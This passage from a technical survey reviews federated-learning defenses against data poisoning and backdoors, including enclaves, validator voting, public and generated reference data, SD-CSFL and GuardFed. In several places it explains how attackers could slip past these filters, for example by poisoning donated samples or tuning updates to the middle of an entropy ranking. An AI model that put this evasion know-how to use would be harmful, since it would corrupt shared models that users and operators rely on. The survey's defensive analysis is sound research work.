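In the version of DiverseFL with 23 clients, the enclave passes the guiding updates to the ordinary server, which compares them with the clients' updates. Guiding updates can leak data, just as clients' updates can, and each one is computed from a very small sample. A later version of the paper extends the enclave's protection to the guiding updates and presents the design as compatible with secure aggregation.

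In *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Egger and Bitar (2025) try to combine privacy and robustness without special hardware. They use cryptographic secret sharing so that the server can apply a robust aggregation rule to non-IID clients without learning their individual data. Their method needs no donated samples, but it adds substantial communication, which they try to reduce by changing how clients estimate their updates.

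An enclave can prove which code it runs, but this proves nothing about whether the data that a client puts in are honest.

### A malicious volunteer

An attacker can exploit this by poisoning the sample as well as the update. If a client labels every 4 as a 9 in both its training data and its uploaded sample, the enclave trains on the same wrong labels, the guiding update points in the same direction as the malicious update, and the server accepts the malicious update. The experiments test only clients that gave clean samples and misbehaved afterwards. DiverseFL is best suited to a hospital whose software breaks or whose server is hacked after training begins. The paper's later title, *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning*, describes this use more accurately than the original.

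Keeping a separate reference for each client has mixed effects on poisoning. If one of 20 equal contributors to a pooled dataset submits poisoned samples, it controls 5% of the reference that the server applies to everyone. In DiverseFL, it controls its entire reference but no other client's. The attacker can get its own updates accepted more easily but can't cause the server to reject honest clients.

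Prakash and colleagues suggest inspecting the samples before training. In their example, the US National Institutes of Health coordinates a group of hospitals on cancer research, and its experts look for corrupted samples. That would work for medical images with wrong labels, but the experts would have to see the samples, which conflicts with the promise that they never leave the enclave. Prakash and colleagues also suggest checking the labels with a small pretrained model inside the enclave, which preserves privacy.

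Neither check is much use for a phone keyboard. A real person might type a sentence that praises a particular brand, so it isn't visibly wrong in the way a picture of a 4 labeled as a 9 is. An attacker could also enroll many devices among the millions of phones and have each upload a few such sentences.

### Volunteers who check the model themselves

Volunteers can help without giving the server any data if they run the tests on their own devices. In *BaFFLe* (2020), the server sends the updated global model to a group of clients, who test it on their private data and vote on whether it looks poisoned. If the vote goes against it, the server keeps the previous model. Because the clients test the combined model, the server doesn't need to see individual updates, so the method works with secure aggregation. However, rejecting a round also wastes the honest clients' work.

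Many voters together have far more varied data than any root dataset. But some of them may be malicious, and *BaFFLe* notes that they can vote against a clean model to block training or vote for a poisoned one.

A simple voting rule with invented numbers shows the trade-off between these two risks. Suppose ten clients vote, three of them are malicious, and the server rejects a model when enough of them object. The threshold must be at least four, or the three attackers could block every update. A poisoned model is then rejected only if at least four of the seven honest voters notice the problem. This is realistic for a backdoor that affects many sentences. But if the trigger is a phrase that only one user in a hundred ever types, and only those users would notice, the chance of four objections is about one in three million.

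In *FLShield*, Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) use participants' data to validate clients' models before the server combines them. They consider a clean dataset at the server often impractical and contrary to the basic idea of federated learning. Checking before aggregation can let the server keep the honest updates in a round, but some clients then test models derived from other clients' private data. They report that FLShield resists poisoning and backdoor attacks, including one designed with the defense in mind, and that it protects against attempts to reconstruct local data from updates, but the method still depends on honest validators.

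Checking also adds work for phones. A validator that tests 100 separate models of 1.4 million parameters, at four bytes per parameter, must download 560 megabytes. Testing a single combined model of that size requires downloading less than six megabytes.

*Precision Guided Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kumar, Mohan and Machiry, 2024) describes FedZZ, a system that checks each client's update on the client's own device. FedZZ divides the clients into groups and sends each client the combined update of another group. A protected environment on the device compares this with the client's own update and signals the server to discard the client's update if the two differ too much. When half of the clients were malicious, FedZZ kept 67% accuracy, compared with 43% for the next best method.

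FedZZ assumes that attackers can change a device's data but not its training code or messages, which rules out model poisoning. Its server holds trusted data, although Kumar and colleagues present the method as needing no root dataset. In every round, the server measures the global model's accuracy on test data and uses the result to regroup the clients.

### A few clients known to be honest

As an alternative to clean data on the server, *H+* (Zuo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the server already knows a group of honest clients, possibly just one. The server averages these clients' updates and uses the result as its reference. The clients' data stay where they are, so this arrangement needs no upload or enclave.

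H+ then compares short, randomly chosen slices of each client's update with the same slices of the reference. For a parameter with value x in the reference and y in the client's update, the similarity is |x| / (|y − x| + |x|), which is 1 if the values are equal and 1/3 if the client has reversed the sign. The server averages these similarities over a slice, subtracts a penalty based on the slice's length, and keeps the clients with the highest scores. It repeats this with other slices and aggregates only the updates from clients it kept every time.

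In tests with 50 clients and non-IID data, H+ reached a peak accuracy of 41% to 43% on a benchmark of small photographs when attackers made up 90% of the system, compared with 25% to 30% for FLTrust. The results table labels the H+ runs only as using clean data. It doesn't separate runs that used a dataset on the server from runs that used known honest clients, so it doesn't show how well a single honest client would work as the reference.

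One client is likely to be a poor reference when data are non-IID. The server would score every client by how closely it resembles one person or one hospital, much as FLTrust did when its whole root dataset came from one class. H+ also requires the operator to set how many clients to keep in each comparison, ideally close to the number of honest ones. Setting this number five too low lowered accuracy by up to about four percentage points in one set of tests, and in practice an operator would not know the right number.

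For a phone system, the obvious candidates are employees' own phones. They would supply text that employees typed in private, although it would still reflect the dialects and ages of the company's staff. The server would also have to recognize these phones and get them to take part in every round, which ordinary cross-device systems can't do.

A group of hospitals can meet this assumption much more easily. The coordinating hospital can take part as a client, and its staff can inspect its own records without sending them anywhere. But an attacker who later breaks into that hospital's system controls the reference for all the others.

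## Public data as a stand-in: judging CIFAR-10 clients with STL-10 images

A provider can also download public data instead of collecting data from its users. This doesn't reduce the users' privacy, and there is far more public data, such as photographs, recordings and text, than employees could produce by hand. But other people collected it for other purposes, so it will differ from the clients' data.

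Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, tested a defense under this kind of mismatch. In one experiment, 1,000 clients split the CIFAR-10 photographs, about 50 each, while the server held 900 labeled images from STL-10, a collection taken from ImageNet. The server had 100 images for each of nine classes that resemble CIFAR-10's. It had no images of frogs, the remaining CIFAR-10 class.

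In the other experiment, 450 clients hold handwritten EMNIST characters in 45 classes. The server makes its own 900 characters by printing each letter or digit in a cursive font, at five angles and four sizes. Many EMNIST classes mix capital and small letters, but the server has only one of the two forms.

Both datasets are poor substitutes for the clients' data. A model trained on the server's data alone reached only about 22% accuracy on either task.

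### How the server filters and trains

In each round, 20 random clients send updates. The server first filters them, in one of two ways. Both use d, the direction in which the loss on the server's own data falls fastest. The angle filter keeps an update if it is within 90 degrees of d. The loss filter gives each update Δ the score

Δ · d − ρ·|Δ|²

which estimates how much the update would reduce the server's loss, with a penalty for length. Mai and colleagues set ρ to 0.1 and drop the half of the updates with the lowest scores.

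The server then combines the remaining updates by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and caps the length of the result. It trains the new global model on its own 900 images before sending it out. FLTrust avoids this training step because of the risk from attackers. Mai and colleagues limit that risk by giving the server's data a small weight in training.

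Half of the attackers train honestly, then reverse their update and multiply it by a random factor between 0.1 and 10.1. The others train on labels shifted by one class.

### What the filter and the training each contribute

The table shows test accuracy in the milder of two non-IID settings. Every row includes the geometric median and the length cap. In the rows with server training, the server's data has a weight of 0.1.

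| Use of the server's data | CIFAR-10, no attackers | 30% attackers | 60% attackers | EMNIST, no attackers | 30% attackers | 60% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 66% | 9% | 86% | 83% | 4% |
| Training only | 74% | 65% | 10% | 86% | 83% | 6% |
| Angle filter only | 69% | 43% | 13% | 84% | 71% | 19% |
| Loss filter only | 72% | 57% | 10% | 85% | 71% | 2% |
| Angle filter and training | 72% | 67% | 12% | 85% | 84% | 32% |
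| Loss filter and training | 72% | 70% | 53% | 85% | 85% | 75% |

With 30% attackers, the geometric median provides most of the protection, and it needs no server data. When Mai and colleagues replaced it with plain averaging on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 11–12%. Adding a filter without the training also lowered accuracy. They attribute this to the untuned filter removing honest clients, when the median already tolerates malicious updates up to half of the total. Training without a filter changed almost nothing. Together, the loss filter and the training raised accuracy by 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 on EMNIST.

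When 60% of clients are attackers, the filter and the training each fail alone but work together, so the gain can't be divided between them. A typical round of 20 clients includes about 12 attackers. If the loss filter dropped ten of them, eight honest clients and two attackers would remain, and the median would work again.

An attacker is unlikely to control 60% of the phones in a system with millions, so the 30% columns better indicate what such a system would gain. Even at 30%, attackers would have a majority by chance in about 25 of the 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10.

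It is less obvious why the loss filter needs the training. Mai and colleagues describe the server as an extra honest learner that corrects the combined model. Another, simpler reason may be that repeated training on the same 900 images should flatten the server's loss, making d small so that the length penalty determines the ranking.

For example, suppose d is (4, 3). An honest update of (3, 4) scores 21.5, and a short malicious update of (−1.2, −0.5) scores −6.5. If d shrinks to (0.04, 0.03), the honest update scores −2.3 and the malicious one −0.2, so the malicious one ranks higher. The filter would then mainly remove long updates. That would catch most of the reversed updates in these tests, because their random factor exceeds 1 about nine times in ten. This behavior would also fit the finding that accuracy stayed about the same for any ρ between 0.1 and 1. The experiments don't test this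 explanation. If it is correct, the good results depend more on attackers sending oversized updates than on STL-10's resemblance to CIFAR-10.

The weight given to the server's data can also greatly affect accuracy. On EMNIST with 60% attackers, the loss filter gave 21% accuracy at a weight of 0.05, 75% at 0.1 and 80% at 0.2. But with the angle filter, accuracy on EMNIST fell to 68% at a weight of 0.5 even with no attackers, because the model settled where the server's loss was low and the filter then rejected the honest clients' updates. The loss filter can't get stuck this way because it always keeps half of the updates. An operator who doesn't know how many clients are malicious would have trouble choosing a safe weight in advance.

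Mai and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear how well the model recognized frogs. Frogs make up a tenth of the test images, and the loss filter with training lowered accuracy by only 2 points when nobody attacked, so the model probably still recognized most of them. This is less reassuring for a client whose photographs are nearly all frogs, because its updates may not reduce the server's loss.

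### How closely the data must match

How closely the public data must match the clients' data depends on what the server measures. Loss requires a close match because it compares a model's predictions with labels. The public data must have the clients' classes and resemble their data enough for an honest client's model to classify it correctly.

Park, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Sageflow*, combine loss with a measurement that needs no labels. Their server holds labeled public data amounting to 1–2% of the whole dataset, about as much as one device has. It first computes the entropy of each client's model on every public example:

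−(p_1·ln p_1 + p_2·ln p_2 + … + p_Q·ln p_Q)

where p_q is the probability that the model gives to class q. With ten classes, the entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 2.3 when it gives every class the same probability. The server drops models whose average entropy is above a threshold. It then weights each remaining model by the client's number of examples divided by a power of the model's loss, so a high loss means little influence.

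Entropy and loss detect different attacks. When attackers reversed their updates at a tenth of the usual strength, their models' predictions were almost random, which showed up in the entropy but not the loss. Models trained on wrong labels made wrong predictions with high confidence, so their entropy looked normal and their loss was high.

An entropy check still requires public images that somewhat resemble the clients' data, because an honest model may also be unsure about unfamiliar images. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) benchmarked Sageflow with photographs of house numbers as the public data. For clients with handwritten digits from the USPS dataset, accuracy fell by only 1 to 2 points under one attack but by about 20 under another. The benchmark has no Sageflow results for CIFAR-10 or clothing images, probably because house numbers don't fit any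 of the classes in those datasets.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Fabricated Flips*, propose a defense called REFD that ignores whether individual answers are right. The server runs each client's model on a reference dataset and computes two values. The confidence V is the average probability of the model's top answer. The balance B is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the number of images that the model assigns to each class. The score is

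D = 2·B·V / (B + V)

and the server rejects the updates with the lowest scores, two out of ten in the experiments. Labels matter only for building the reference dataset, which must have equal numbers of each class. If half of its images were cats, an accurate model would look biased towards cats.

On the most non-IID version of Fashion-MNIST, REFD kept accuracy above 70% under two attacks, compared with about 40% for Bulyan, a rule that combines Krum with a trimmed mean. REFD was less effective than other defenses against the Min-Max attack, which should barely affect balance or confidence.

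The formula also gives confidence little influence. If B is 0.1, lowering V from 0.9 to 0.3 reduces the score only from 0.18 to 0.15. This may be why, in a milder non-IID setting, an attack that lowers confidence still reduced accuracy by about 10 points under REFD, while one that biases the model towards a class reduced it by less than 2.

REFD's reference images were the benchmarks' own test images, which match the clients' data and also served to measure the final accuracy. These results therefore don't show how REFD would perform with public data from another source. Using 1,000 reference images instead of 10,000 made no significant difference.

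The data can be even more limited if the server only compares the clients' models with each other. In *FLARE*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) feed about ten unlabeled examples through every client's model and record the output of its second-to-last layer. Honest models tend to produce similar outputs, while poisoned models produce different ones even when their parameters are close to those of honest models. The server measures the distance between the outputs of every pair of models and gives more weight to models that are often another model's nearest neighbor.

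FLARE's examples only have to make poisoned models react differently from honest ones. However, the method requires an honest majority because it judges clients against each other instead of against labels. Wang and colleagues assume that one or more trusted clients donate the examples, rather than drawing them from public data, which is easier when the server needs ten examples than when it needs 900. According to *PenTiDef* (2026), two later methods, FedCC and Fed-LSAE, compare internal representations without extra data, although FedCC's representations can be unstable when clients' data is non-IID.

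BackdoorIndicator, a defense from 2024, deliberately uses unrelated data. *Coward* (2025) explains that it works because a new backdoor helps to preserve an older one with the same target label. The server plants a harmless backdoor in the global model before sending it out. For example, it could train a photo classifier to label certain pictures of handwriting "truck". If a client then plants a backdoor that also leads to "truck", the server's backdoor survives in the returned model. The server tests each client's model on the unrelated pictures. If accuracy for one class is unusually high, it flags the client as malicious and identifies that class as the attacker's target.

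Neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to some arbitrary class with high confidence, which can make an honest client look malicious. If the client's model labels all handwriting "truck", for example, it gets every picture in the server's "truck" group right. *Coward* adds that planting the unrelated data makes this bias worse.

Training on public data can also work when the data don't closely match the clients' data. *DART* (Bekdache and Shanbhag, 2025) uses unlabeled images at the server to make a CIFAR-10 model more robust to noise, blur and bad weather, rather than to attackers. The server trains a copy of the global model to match the original's predictions and to keep its own predictions consistent when the server distorts an image. Accuracy on distorted images was 80.7% after training with 50,000 images from CIFAR-100 and 80.9% with 50,000 from Tiny ImageNet. The choice of dataset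 hardly mattered because the global model supplied the training targets. But when the clients' data were extremely non-IID, this training sometimes lowered accuracy on distorted images.

According to Mai and colleagues, labeled server data can help with training and filtering if they differ less from the honest clients' combined data than the clients' data differ from one another. If every client has photographs of only one or two classes, nine classes of STL-10 may resemble the combined data better than any single client's photographs do. A mismatch that would be harmless in that case could be serious if the clients had nearly identical data.

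### What public data leave out

Missing classes are the easiest mismatch to notice because the provider can compare two lists of labels. Differences within a class are harder to detect. A public collection of skin photographs may have the right diseases but come from hospital cameras, while the clients use cheap phones in poor light. Speech recordings may lack a dialect, and Wikipedia text contains few sentences like those in private messages. Park and colleagues give anonymous medical data as an example of data a server could use, but such data reflect the hospitals that released them.

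Combining several sources can add variety, but the mix of classes may still be wrong. FLTrust's skew tests show that a wrong mix alone can make a direction test fail.

Licenses rule out some public datasets. ImageNet's access terms, for example, allow only non-commercial research and education, so a company could not assume it was free to repeat the STL-10 experiment. Public data may also contain photographs or records of people who never agreed to this use.

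### Attackers can download the same data

An attacker who guesses that the server uses STL-10 can download it, estimate the server's gradient, and adjust a malicious update until it passes the filter. Hiding which 900 images the server chose would help only a little, because another random sample from the same collection should give a similar gradient. The attackers in Mai's experiments did not try this. FLTrust withstood fully informed attackers, but its root data matched the clients' data.

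In *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the server sends every client, including any attackers, a tiny clean dataset and tells them to include 100 copies of it in their training. The server can build this dataset from open collections. It then checks whether each returned model is as confident about these examples as an honestly trained model would be. The examples hardly need to resemble the clients' data, because the server is testing whether each client trained on them as instructed. (An unrelated defense with the same name uses generators trained by clients.)

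The clean dataset was 0.01% of each benchmark, or about seven images for MNIST, too few to include every digit. When 90% of clients were attackers and the clients' data was strongly non-IID, this defense kept 92.9% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 27.4% for FLTrust with an equally small root dataset. But an attacker could train correctly on the seven images and add a backdoor that affects only other inputs. Jiang and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack, including a backdoor, but none designed to exploit the shared images.

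Public data can also help attackers build backdoors. Zhang and colleagues describe edge-case backdoors, which target rare inputs that ordinary training and test data are unlikely to contain. For a model trained on MNIST, an attacker can take unusual digits from ARDIS, a collection of historical handwriting. The server could download ARDIS too, but it would have to guess which of many collections the attacker had used. An attacker may also be able to tamper with a web-collected dataset before the server downloads it.

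A shortage of public data can hurt the defender more than the attacker. Huang and colleagues show that attackers can manage without any. Their malicious clients use the global model to generate artificial images, then train on them with misleading labels. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy from 50% to about 24% when the server used Multi-Krum.

### Traffic signs and a new app

Traffic-sign recognition is a good task for public data. A carmaker that trains a model across its customers' cars can use collections such as Germany's GTSRB, which has about 39,000 labeled training images in 43 classes. Each country also publishes the official designs of its signs. The carmaker would still need signs from other countries, and photographs taken at night, in snow and through its own cameras, but it knows which cases are missing and can photograph many of them itself. It should also assume that any attacker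 has the same public images.

Huang and colleagues mention a task at the other extreme, in which a software company wants to model how people use its tool. Suppose the company has just released an app and wants to predict which menu item a user will open next. Nobody outside the company has collected such data, because the menus are new. Records from another app would have different labels and reflect different habits. The company might still use them to detect a model that gives random answers, but it couldn't use them to check whether "Export" is the right prediction after "Crop".

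## Images from a pretrained generator: SD-CSFL and Stable Diffusion

STL-10 has no frog images, so the server in Mai's experiment had to judge its clients without any. A provider with a text-to-image generator can create them from a text description, which also serves as the label. This requires no data or extra work from the clients, and the server can choose how many images of each class it holds.

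### From class names to labeled images

*SD-CSFL* (Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, 2026) automates both steps. It uses ChatGPT-3.5 to list attributes that vary within the task, such as species, feather color and surroundings for birds. It then combines randomly chosen attributes into prompts, such as one for a green parrot on a wooden branch in a forest. Stable Diffusion v2, a publicly available image generator, produces an image from each prompt.

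This gave the server 14,523 images for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 20,475 for 525 bird species, or 39 per species. In the experiments, 30 clients split the real training photographs, so the server holds seven to nine times as many images as an average client. Staff producing images by hand for FLTrust would have needed weeks to make that many.

### Scoring a client by its uncertainty

The server runs each client's model on the generated images and calculates the average entropy of its predictions, the measure of uncertainty that Sageflow uses. It keeps client i, whose average is s_i, if

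Q(δ/2) ≤ s_i ≤ Q(1 − δ/2)

where Q(x) is the score that a share x of this round's clients fall below. Alharbi and colleagues set δ to 0.60 in all their main experiments, so the server keeps clients between the 30th and 70th percentiles and averages their models.

Suppose there are three classes and one image of a frog. A model that gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.39. One that gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has an entropy of 1.09, almost the maximum of 1.10. Now suppose that ten clients have these average scores, the last two of them malicious:

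0.31, 0.35, 0.38, 0.41, 0.44, 0.48, 0.52, 0.57, 0.90, 1.20

The 30th percentile is about 0.40 and the 70th is about 0.54. The server keeps the four clients with values from 0.41 to 0.52. It drops both attackers and four honest clients.

The score does not use the labels, so a model that classifies the frog as a truck with 90% confidence also gets 0.39. Sageflow catches such models by also measuring loss. SD-CSFL's prompts supply labels, but it uses them only to balance the classes, and its experiments include no attack that only flips labels.

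### Generated images against real ones

Alharbi and colleagues made 20%, 40% or 60% of the 30 clients malicious and tested five attacks. Two are designed to lower the model's accuracy. IPM pushes the combined update away from the true direction, and ALiE keeps every parameter within the normal range of honest updates. The other three plant backdoors, with each attacker poisoning half of its local data. A3FL keeps adjusting its trigger to the global model, F3BA flips the signs of a small set of parameters, and CerP coordinates several attackers whose models stay close to honest ones.

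SD-CSFL beat the ten defenses it was compared with, improving detection of the first kind of attack by up to 35% and reducing backdoor success by 80%. The ten did not include FLTrust or Sageflow, so the results don't show whether generated images are better than a hundred real ones used in another way.

A more useful comparison for the choice of data is between SD-CSFL with the generated images and SD-CSFL with real CIFAR-10 photographs held back from the clients. The real photographs gave slightly better accuracy, which Alharbi and colleagues attribute to their closer match with the clients' data. Both versions performed well against the backdoors.

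This is encouraging for a provider that has no real data, since generated images performed only slightly worse than real ones. But the comparison covers only CIFAR-10 and only a score that ignores labels. A server that measured loss on the same images would need honest clients' models to classify them correctly.

The results also get weaker when the clients' data differ more. In Alharbi and colleagues' tests with a more skewed division of CIFAR-10, A3FL had these effects:

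| A3FL attackers | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 60% | below 20% |
| 40% | above 50% | up to 40% |
| 60% | above 40% | up to about 60% |

When 60% of the clients were attackers, the trigger's success rate peaked above 50%. Even this division of the data is milder than the one in Zhao's experiments with clients that each held data from only one class.

### Why the images look like paintings

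The generated images are deliberately unrealistic. The method for producing them comes from *Multi-Armed Bandit Approach for Optimizing Training on Synthetic Data*, in which Kerim, Marcolino and colleagues (2024) made photorealistic and artistic versions of CIFAR-10 and the bird collection. Their artistic prompts for a dataset of car accidents included "vibrant color splashes, abstract shapes, and bold brushstrokes".

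Alharbi and colleagues chose the artistic style because they expected it to separate the clients more clearly. On a stylized cat, models from honest clients should give steady entropy, while those from malicious clients should give higher and more erratic values. This is plausible, because if every model classifies an ordinary photograph of a cat with high confidence, all the scores are close to zero and there is little to compare. Predictions on a strange picture are less certain, so a small change in a model's parameters may visibly change its score.

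The evidence for this choice is thin, though. The real photographs did slightly better than the paintings, so any extra sensitivity did not make up for the mismatch. The paper does not test SD-CSFL with photorealistic generated images, which would have been the obvious comparison and which Kerim and colleagues had already made. In the appendix, Alharbi and colleagues describe their own images as photorealistic, which contradicts the main text.

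Class balance had a clearer effect. An unbalanced set of generated images lowered accuracy and let more backdoors through when the clients' data were non-IID, but made no significant difference when the data were IID. FLTrust's skew tests showed a similar problem, but a provider with a generator can correct an imbalance by generating more images of the missing classes.

### What the percentile rule does to 30 clients

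With δ at 0.60, the rule keeps about 12 of 30 clients in every round and drops the nine with the lowest scores and the nine with the highest, whether there are no attackers or 18. Alharbi and colleagues explain that ALiE and the backdoors raise a model's entropy, so one case to check is when every attacker scores higher than every honest client.

| Attackers among 30 clients | Attackers dropped | Honest clients dropped | Clients kept | Malicious share of those kept |
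|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 12 honest | 0% |
| 6 (20%) | 6 | 12 | 12 honest | 0% |
| 12 (40%) | 9 | 9 | 9 honest, 3 malicious | 25% |
| 18 (60%) | 9 | 9 | 3 honest, 9 malicious | 75% |

When 20% of clients are malicious, the rule removes every attacker but also discards half of the honest clients' work. At 60%, it does worse than plain averaging because it raises the malicious share from 60% to 75%. It would remove all 18 attackers only if nine scored below the honest clients and nine scored above them.

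It is therefore surprising that SD-CSFL did well with 60% attackers in the main experiments. Part of the reason may be that the server sends the next global model only to the clients it kept, while rejected clients go on training their old copies. A model that trains longer on one client's data may become more confident, which would lower its entropy and could move some attackers from the top of the ranking to the bottom. This is only a guess, and the same would happen to honest clients that the server had rejected.

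The detection rates are also hard to reconcile with the rule. With 40% attackers and the milder division of data, Alharbi and colleagues report that the method caught every attacker and rejected 17% of the honest clients at δ = 0.60. That is 12 attackers and about three honest clients, or 15 in total. But the rule drops 18 clients, so it should reject about 33% of the honest ones.

They also tried keeping every client whose score is within half a standard deviation of the median, instead of removing a fixed share. In the same setting, this rule caught 93% of attackers and rejected only 6% of honest clients. On the more skewed data, it caught 67% of attackers and rejected 18% of honest clients. An operator who expects few attackers might still prefer it, since it can keep nearly every client in a round with little or no attack activity.

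The percentile rule is unlikely to drop clients at random. Someone whose photographs are unusual may have an unusual score in every round, for the same reason that FLTrust rejected the dialect writer. Under SD-CSFL, that person also stops receiving the improved model. The server can instead send rejected clients a slightly noisy copy of the model. This keeps them in training, but it made the results fluctuate and sometimes let a few more backdoor attempts succeed.

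This design suits 30 known institutions better than millions of phones. A phone that takes part only once can't be readmitted in a later round if it is excluded. In a round with 500 phones, the server would discard the updates from about 300. Like FLTrust, SD-CSFL conflicts with secure aggregation. Computation is less of a problem. Scoring took 19 seconds per round, and the time grows in proportion to the number of clients, so 500 clients would take between five and six minutes for a model of similar size.

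### What the conformal guarantee covers

Alharbi and colleagues support the percentile rule with conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds without assuming a distribution of scores. The usual form compares a new example's score with the scores of examples known to be good. If the new example is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, its score has a known chance of falling outside a given range.

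SD-CSFL is claimed to guarantee that the server rejects an honest client with probability at most δ. At the setting used in the experiments, this bound allows the server to reject 60% of honest clients. The guarantee does not limit how many attackers get through.

An attack can break the conditions that even this limited guarantee depends on. SD-CSFL sets its thresholds from the scores of all clients in the round, including malicious ones, rather than from clients known to be honest. In the last row of the table above, the server rejects nine of the 12 honest clients, or 75%, which is over the limit. Non-IID data are also a problem because honest clients are then no longer interchangeable. The limit may hold on average while the server rejects one unusual honest client in almost every round.

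Without attackers, the guarantee adds little to the rule itself. If the server drops 60% of the clients and all of them are honest and interchangeable, each has a 60% chance of being dropped.

An attacker that knows the rule would aim for the middle of the ranking. It could train an honest copy of the model, measure that copy's entropy on images from Stable Diffusion, and train its malicious model to match. As with STL-10, keeping the server's images secret wouldn't help much, because anyone can download the generator. In the worst case, 12 attackers among 30 clients could take all 12 places between the percentiles and leave every honest client outside. None of the five attacks in the experiments was designed to do this.

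### Turning 1% of the records into 5%

Institutions hold much of their data in tables, and an image generator can't help with those. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts with a few real records and uses a statistical model, the Gaussian copula, to produce more. The server holds 1% of the original training data and generates another 4%. For a dataset of 6,000 people, that would be 60 real records and 240 artificial ones.

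The copula separates the values in each column from the relationships between columns. For each value x in a column, the server finds the share u of records at or below it, then converts u into the matching point z on a standard bell curve:

u = F(x), z = Φ⁻¹(u)

F is the cumulative distribution of the column's values, and Φ is that of the bell curve. Once every column is on this common scale, the server calculates the correlations between columns. It then draws new sets of z values with the same correlations and converts them back into records with x = F⁻¹(Φ(z)).

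For example, suppose the server draws 1.0 for age and 0.3 for income, which correspond to the 84th and 62nd percentiles. If those percentiles in the 60 real records are 52 years and $41,000, the new record describes a 52-year-old who earns $41,000, even if no such person is in the sample.

The method produces new combinations but hardly any new information. If the oldest of the 60 people in the real sample is 70, the copula has no basis for generating an 85-year-old, and it can't add an occupation that none of them has. If someone has tampered with the real records, the copula will copy the damage into the artificial ones.

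GuardFed uses these records to protect fairness as well as accuracy. Some of its attackers swap a sensitive attribute, such as gender, in their training data so that the model treats two groups differently. The server gives each client the trust score

Trust = c · e^(−τ·Fair)

where c is a cosine score like FLTrust's and τ sets how much fairness counts. Fair is the gap between two groups in how often the client's model correctly gives a positive answer. With c = 0.8 and τ = 5, a gap of 0.1 gives a score of 0.49 and a gap of 0.4 gives 0.11. The server averages the updates whose scores are above a threshold.

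In tests on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, one fifth of the clients were malicious, some attacking fairness and the others accuracy. With non-IID clients, GuardFed reached 65.8% accuracy and a fairness gap of 0.055, compared with 63.2% and 0.217 for FLTrust. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, the gap was 0.015 for GuardFed and 0.220 for FLTrust. But taking the median of the clients' updates gave a gap of 0.018 on Adult, with almost the same accuracy and no server data.

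Li and colleagues also varied the amount of server data on Adult from 1%, all of it real, to 10%, and both accuracy and fairness improved as they added artificial records. The copula can't supply information missing from the real records, so the benefit probably comes from training the reference model on more varied combinations, so that it overfits the few real records less. They didn't compare the artificial records with an equal number of extra real ones. The real 1% also came from the benchmark's own training data, so this provider, like the one in the FLTrust experiments, started with a sample that matched its clients' data.

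### Generated images for blurred and noisy photographs

Training a model on generated images is more demanding than using them to rank clients. Bekdache and Shanbhag tried it in DART, which prepares a model for corrupted photographs rather than malicious clients. They used images from BigGAN, a 2018 generator, as the server's data. When the clients' data was nearly IID, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 70.8% to 73.7%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 89.8% to 86.4%.

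In a similar experiment with real CIFAR-100 photographs on the server, accuracy rose by 6.9 points on corrupted images and fell by only 1.1 points on clean ones. The choice between two real datasets had hardly affected DART, so using generated images appears to hurt performance more than changing the subject of the photographs. BigGAN is an old generator, and a newer one might narrow the difference.

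### What a generator has never seen

A pretrained generator is best at subjects that people often photograph and describe online, such as cats, trucks and common birds. It is less dependable for 525 bird species that may differ only in wing markings. If it draws the wrong species, SD-CSFL's score may barely change, but a test based on loss would penalize honest clients for recognizing the bird correctly. Someone who knows birds would have to check the images.

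The provider also has to know which classes to ask the generator for. *GPT-FL* (2025) describes a way for the server to learn the names of the clients' classes under secure aggregation. Each client stores its class names in a compact table, and the server reads the names and their counts from the sum of these tables. This works well for bird species, but a class name can itself be private, such as the name of a person in someone's photo album.

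A prompt can't recover details missing from the generator's training data. Stable Diffusion may produce a convincing X-ray without reproducing the noise of one hospital's scanner or the early signs of a rare disease. Its training data also doesn't include a factory's latest defect or the menus of an app released last week. A language model can write validation sentences for a keyboard model, but it has the same problem with what people type only in private.

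### Whose privacy pays for the images

Generating images for SD-CSFL doesn't compromise the clients' privacy, because the server uses nothing from the clients to make them. Alharbi and colleagues checked this by comparing the generated images with CIFAR-10. The average cosine similarity was 0.003, compared with 0.571 between CIFAR-10 and a sample of its own images. This confirms that the generated paintings don't resemble the clients' photographs, which was already likely given how they were made.

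The check doesn't cover the people whose pictures were used to train Stable Diffusion. The training set was a huge collection of captioned images from the web, and most of the people in those images never agreed to that use. Image generators can sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, so a generated dataset may contain a real person's photograph even if it contains nothing from a client. Anyone who can put pictures on the web may also have some influence on what such a generator learns.

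A hospital could get more realistic scans by training a generator on its own patients' records. The images might match the clients' data much better, but the training would put the patients' privacy at risk, so the hospital would need their permission or a formal limit on what the generator could reveal about any of them.

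## Synthetic text chosen by private votes from phones: Apple's method

A provider can make generated data more realistic without training a generator on anyone's private records. It generates many candidate examples, has the clients' devices compare the candidates with the data they hold, and keeps those the devices select most often. The devices send back only their selections, with noise added for differential privacy. Apple uses this method to produce synthetic emails.

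### How Apple picks its synthetic emails

Apple described the method in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025). The company wanted to improve features that summarize or rewrite long messages, but it had ruled out collecting its users' emails.

Apple first creates a large set of synthetic messages on many topics, for example with a large language model, without using any information about real emails. One example is "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?" Apple converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as language, topic and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of users' devices. Each device computes embeddings for a few of its owner's recent emails and finds the closest synthetic message.

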